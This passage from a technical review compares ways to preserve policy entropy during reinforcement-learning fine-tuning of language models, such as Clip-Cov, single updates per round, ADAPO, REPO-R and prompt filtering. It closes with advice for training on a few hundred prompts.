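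A control for Clip-Cov skipped the same share of tokens but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.058 nats, compared with 0.209 with Clip-Cov, so the way Clip-Cov chooses tokens matters for entropy. That choice made almost no difference to accuracy.

Fewer updates also worked better in a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With four updates per round, entropy-guided reweighting made final entropy about five times as high but raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Making one update per round instead raised average accuracy by nearly five points.

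Clip-Cov is also less dependable than it looks in the table. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.0% after training with Clip-Cov, below the untrained model's 50.2%. Yu and colleagues saw the method fail late in a 7-billion-parameter run. But on Qwen3-4B it had the highest Pass@32 of six methods, at 76.9%, compared with 63.5% for GRPO.

### Fewer updates, larger batches and the KL penalty

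He and colleagues examined the number of updates more closely in a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions. They made two or four updates per round, either by splitting the batch or by going through it several times. Both methods drove entropy close to zero within a few steps, and test performance no longer improved consistently. With a single update per round, the model improved more slowly but eventually performed better.

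Splitting a batch also makes each update noisier, so a control experiment used single-update training with batches of 32 and 16 prompts, the same sizes as the split ones. Entropy did not collapse early in either run. The early collapse therefore seems to come from training on rollouts generated by an older version of the policy rather than from small batches.

Extra updates are tempting because they add almost no time. A thousand steps took 114 to 118 hours whether with one, two or four updates, since generating the rollouts took more than three-quarters of that time.

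Changing the amount of sampling had little effect on entropy. With one update per round, He and colleagues found no significant difference in entropy between 16, 32 and 64 prompts per step, or between 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt. With four updates per round, raising the number of prompts from 64 to 256 did not prevent the collapse and may have sped it up. Larger batches and groups improved test performance when extra processors kept the training time about the same.

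Sampling temperature mattered more. At 0.6, entropy started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps, and learning was slower than at 1.0. The higher temperature also helped slightly in Wang and colleagues' single-problem run.

A KL penalty can preserve the reference model's variety, but it also limits useful changes. He and colleagues compared a coefficient of 0.001 with no penalty in the second stage of a run. The penalty pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty lowered Pass@128. Together, these results give little reason to expect a standard penalty to protect diversity in mathematics.

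He et al. also drop groups whose responses all get the same reward, so that a KL penalty or an entropy bonus does not drive the update on prompts with no reward gradient. This step matters more with a small prompt set, since such groups soon make up much of each batch.

### Small prompt sets and a second round of training

Petrenko and colleagues tested entropy control on a set of 563 competition problems and a set of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools and automatic tests check the result. These sets are similar in size to those used in many small-scale projects.

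GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90% in these runs. RLOO, which makes only one update per round and compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, reduced it considerably less. After the numerical fixes, RLOO had the best overall results, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained with it completed 79% of the normal AppWorld test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

They also proposed two methods for runs that need several updates per round. One of them, ADAPO, adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit, starting from 0.28. The limit grows by 5% per step, up to 0.32, when entropy is below its initial value, and shrinks by 5% per step, down to 0.2, when entropy is above it.

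REPO-R, the second method, changes the advantages instead:

$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A|\,L$$

Here *L* is a token's log-probability minus the average at that position, and ζ sets the strength of the adjustment. With ζ at 0.05, a correct token with an advantage of 1 and an *L* of −4 gets an advantage of 1.2. An equally rare wrong token gets −0.8 instead of −1. The adjustment therefore reinforces rare correct tokens more strongly and penalizes rare wrong ones less. The trainer doubles ζ when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high.

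REPO-R and ADAPO both kept entropy steady. REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO. These results show that both methods can work on small prompt sets. The comparison did not vary the number of prompts, so it does not show whether small sets need them more.

In the same study, Petrenko and colleagues tested whether preserving entropy helps a later round of training. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of the two prompt sets, then trained the best checkpoint on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second round, while those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, did better. This held for both orders of the prompt sets, with three random seeds.

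The result supports the idea that a narrowed policy is a poor starting point for more training. However, each model apparently used the same algorithm in both rounds, so REPO-R might have done better in the second round even from a narrowed policy. Switching a GRPO-trained model to REPO-R for the second round would help separate the effect of the starting point from that of the algorithm.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that entropy accumulated over the whole run predicted test accuracy better than final entropy did. This may partly explain why final entropy predicted mathematics accuracy so poorly in Jin and colleagues' runs. The trend Petrenko and colleagues found was weaker on competition mathematics than on AppWorld, where the model had more to discover.

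### Rewriting, filtering and ordering the prompts

Entropy fell more slowly when Liang and colleagues used rephrased problems, and it was steadier when Lu and colleagues varied the instruction templates. Liang and colleagues used 12,000 original problems and Lu and colleagues used 8,500. Liang and colleagues also measured accuracy.

The solutions that a model is trained on before reinforcement learning can also be rewritten. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program converts a worked solution into symbols, applies a rule such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac*, and checks that the answer is unchanged. A language model then puts the new solution into words. To count the balls in three boxes that each hold four red and five blue balls, one version might add four and five and then multiply by three, while another multiplies each number by three and then adds.

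Liu, Chen and colleagues used such solutions for supervised fine-tuning, followed by GRPO. They measured accuracy and the diversity of reasoning, and tracked entropy during GRPO. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher with symbolic rewriting than with paraphrasing across the three models. Compared with the original solutions, symbolic rewriting raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points for the two smaller models and by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

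These differences are hard to trust because the paper gives scores of 76.95% and 75.06% for what appears to be the same setting. Different reasoning steps plausibly help more than different wording, but the experiment does not show that rewriting the prompts themselves during reinforcement learning has the same effect.

Filtering out solved problems follows from the argument about overtraining. He and colleagues remove problems that the untrained model always or never solves, and at the start of each later stage they remove problems that the policy solved every time in the previous stage. They tested six other parts of their recipe separately, but not this filter. Chen and colleagues tested similar rules, including Bayesian Boundary Gating, on about 7,500 problems. They measured accuracy and Pass@k, so the effect on token entropy is less clear.

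Filtering out mastered problems is riskier on a small set. If a policy masters 240 of 300 problems, each of the other 60 will appear five times as often at the same batch size.

The evidence on prompt order is the weakest. Tan and colleagues did not compare their easy-to-hard order with a random one. Shen and colleagues did measure entropy, but they changed the order and the selection of prompts together. *Learning from Less* varied the mix of difficulty, not the order, and did not measure entropy.

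Adding new problems has more direct support. Jin and colleagues found higher entropy and Pass@k in runs with 1,246 problems than in runs with 616, and both measures rose when Liang and colleagues replaced rephrased problems with new ones. If the target field has no more problems available, HEAL's general questions are an alternative, mainly when combined with its extra reward.

### What a few hundred prompts can justify

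Only some of these remedies have evidence from small prompt sets. The table lists the main tests on fewer than about 1,300 prompts.

| Training prompts | Change | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed entropy bonus | Accuracy, entropy | Accuracy up three or four points, but gibberish on the training problem |
| 32, plus 384 general questions | Fixed bonus, Clip-Higher, KL-Cov | Accuracy, entropy | Mixed gains, and incoherent text with the bonus |
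| 32, plus 384 general questions | HEAL | Accuracy, entropy | Higher accuracy than the three methods above |
| 90 or 563 | One update per round, ADAPO, REPO-R | Accuracy, entropy | More stable entropy and better accuracy than the baselines |
| 100 | Mixed difficulty | Accuracy, stability | Stable where easy problems alone were not |
| 384 | Training equally on each distinct solution found | Accuracy, solution diversity | Both improved |
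| 616 to 1,246 | Adding problems | Accuracy, Pass@64, entropy | Entropy and Pass@64 rose, while accuracy changed unevenly |

The evidence for the adaptive bonus, positive-advantage reweighting, dropping likely rollouts, rephrased problems and varied templates comes from training on thousands of prompts. Any of these might work with a few hundred, but their published settings may not carry over, as the entropy bonus shows.

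For someone with 300 prompts, one update per round of sampling is the easiest choice to defend. It adds no new setting, it worked on both of Petrenko and colleagues' small sets, and the larger experiments also support it. A sampling temperature of 1.0 and dropping groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward are also reasonable. If the training system requires several updates per round, an adaptive clipping limit is better supported at this scale than a fixed entropy bonus, and the probability ratios should be computed in full precision.

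Collecting a few hundred more problems with reliable answers would probably help more than paraphrasing the existing ones or tuning their order. This advice relies on one model's results between 616 and 1,246 problems, so the benefit of going from 300 to 600 is a guess. The trainer could check it by setting aside 50 of the problems for testing and comparing accuracy and Pass@k on them before and after adding the new problems to the training set.
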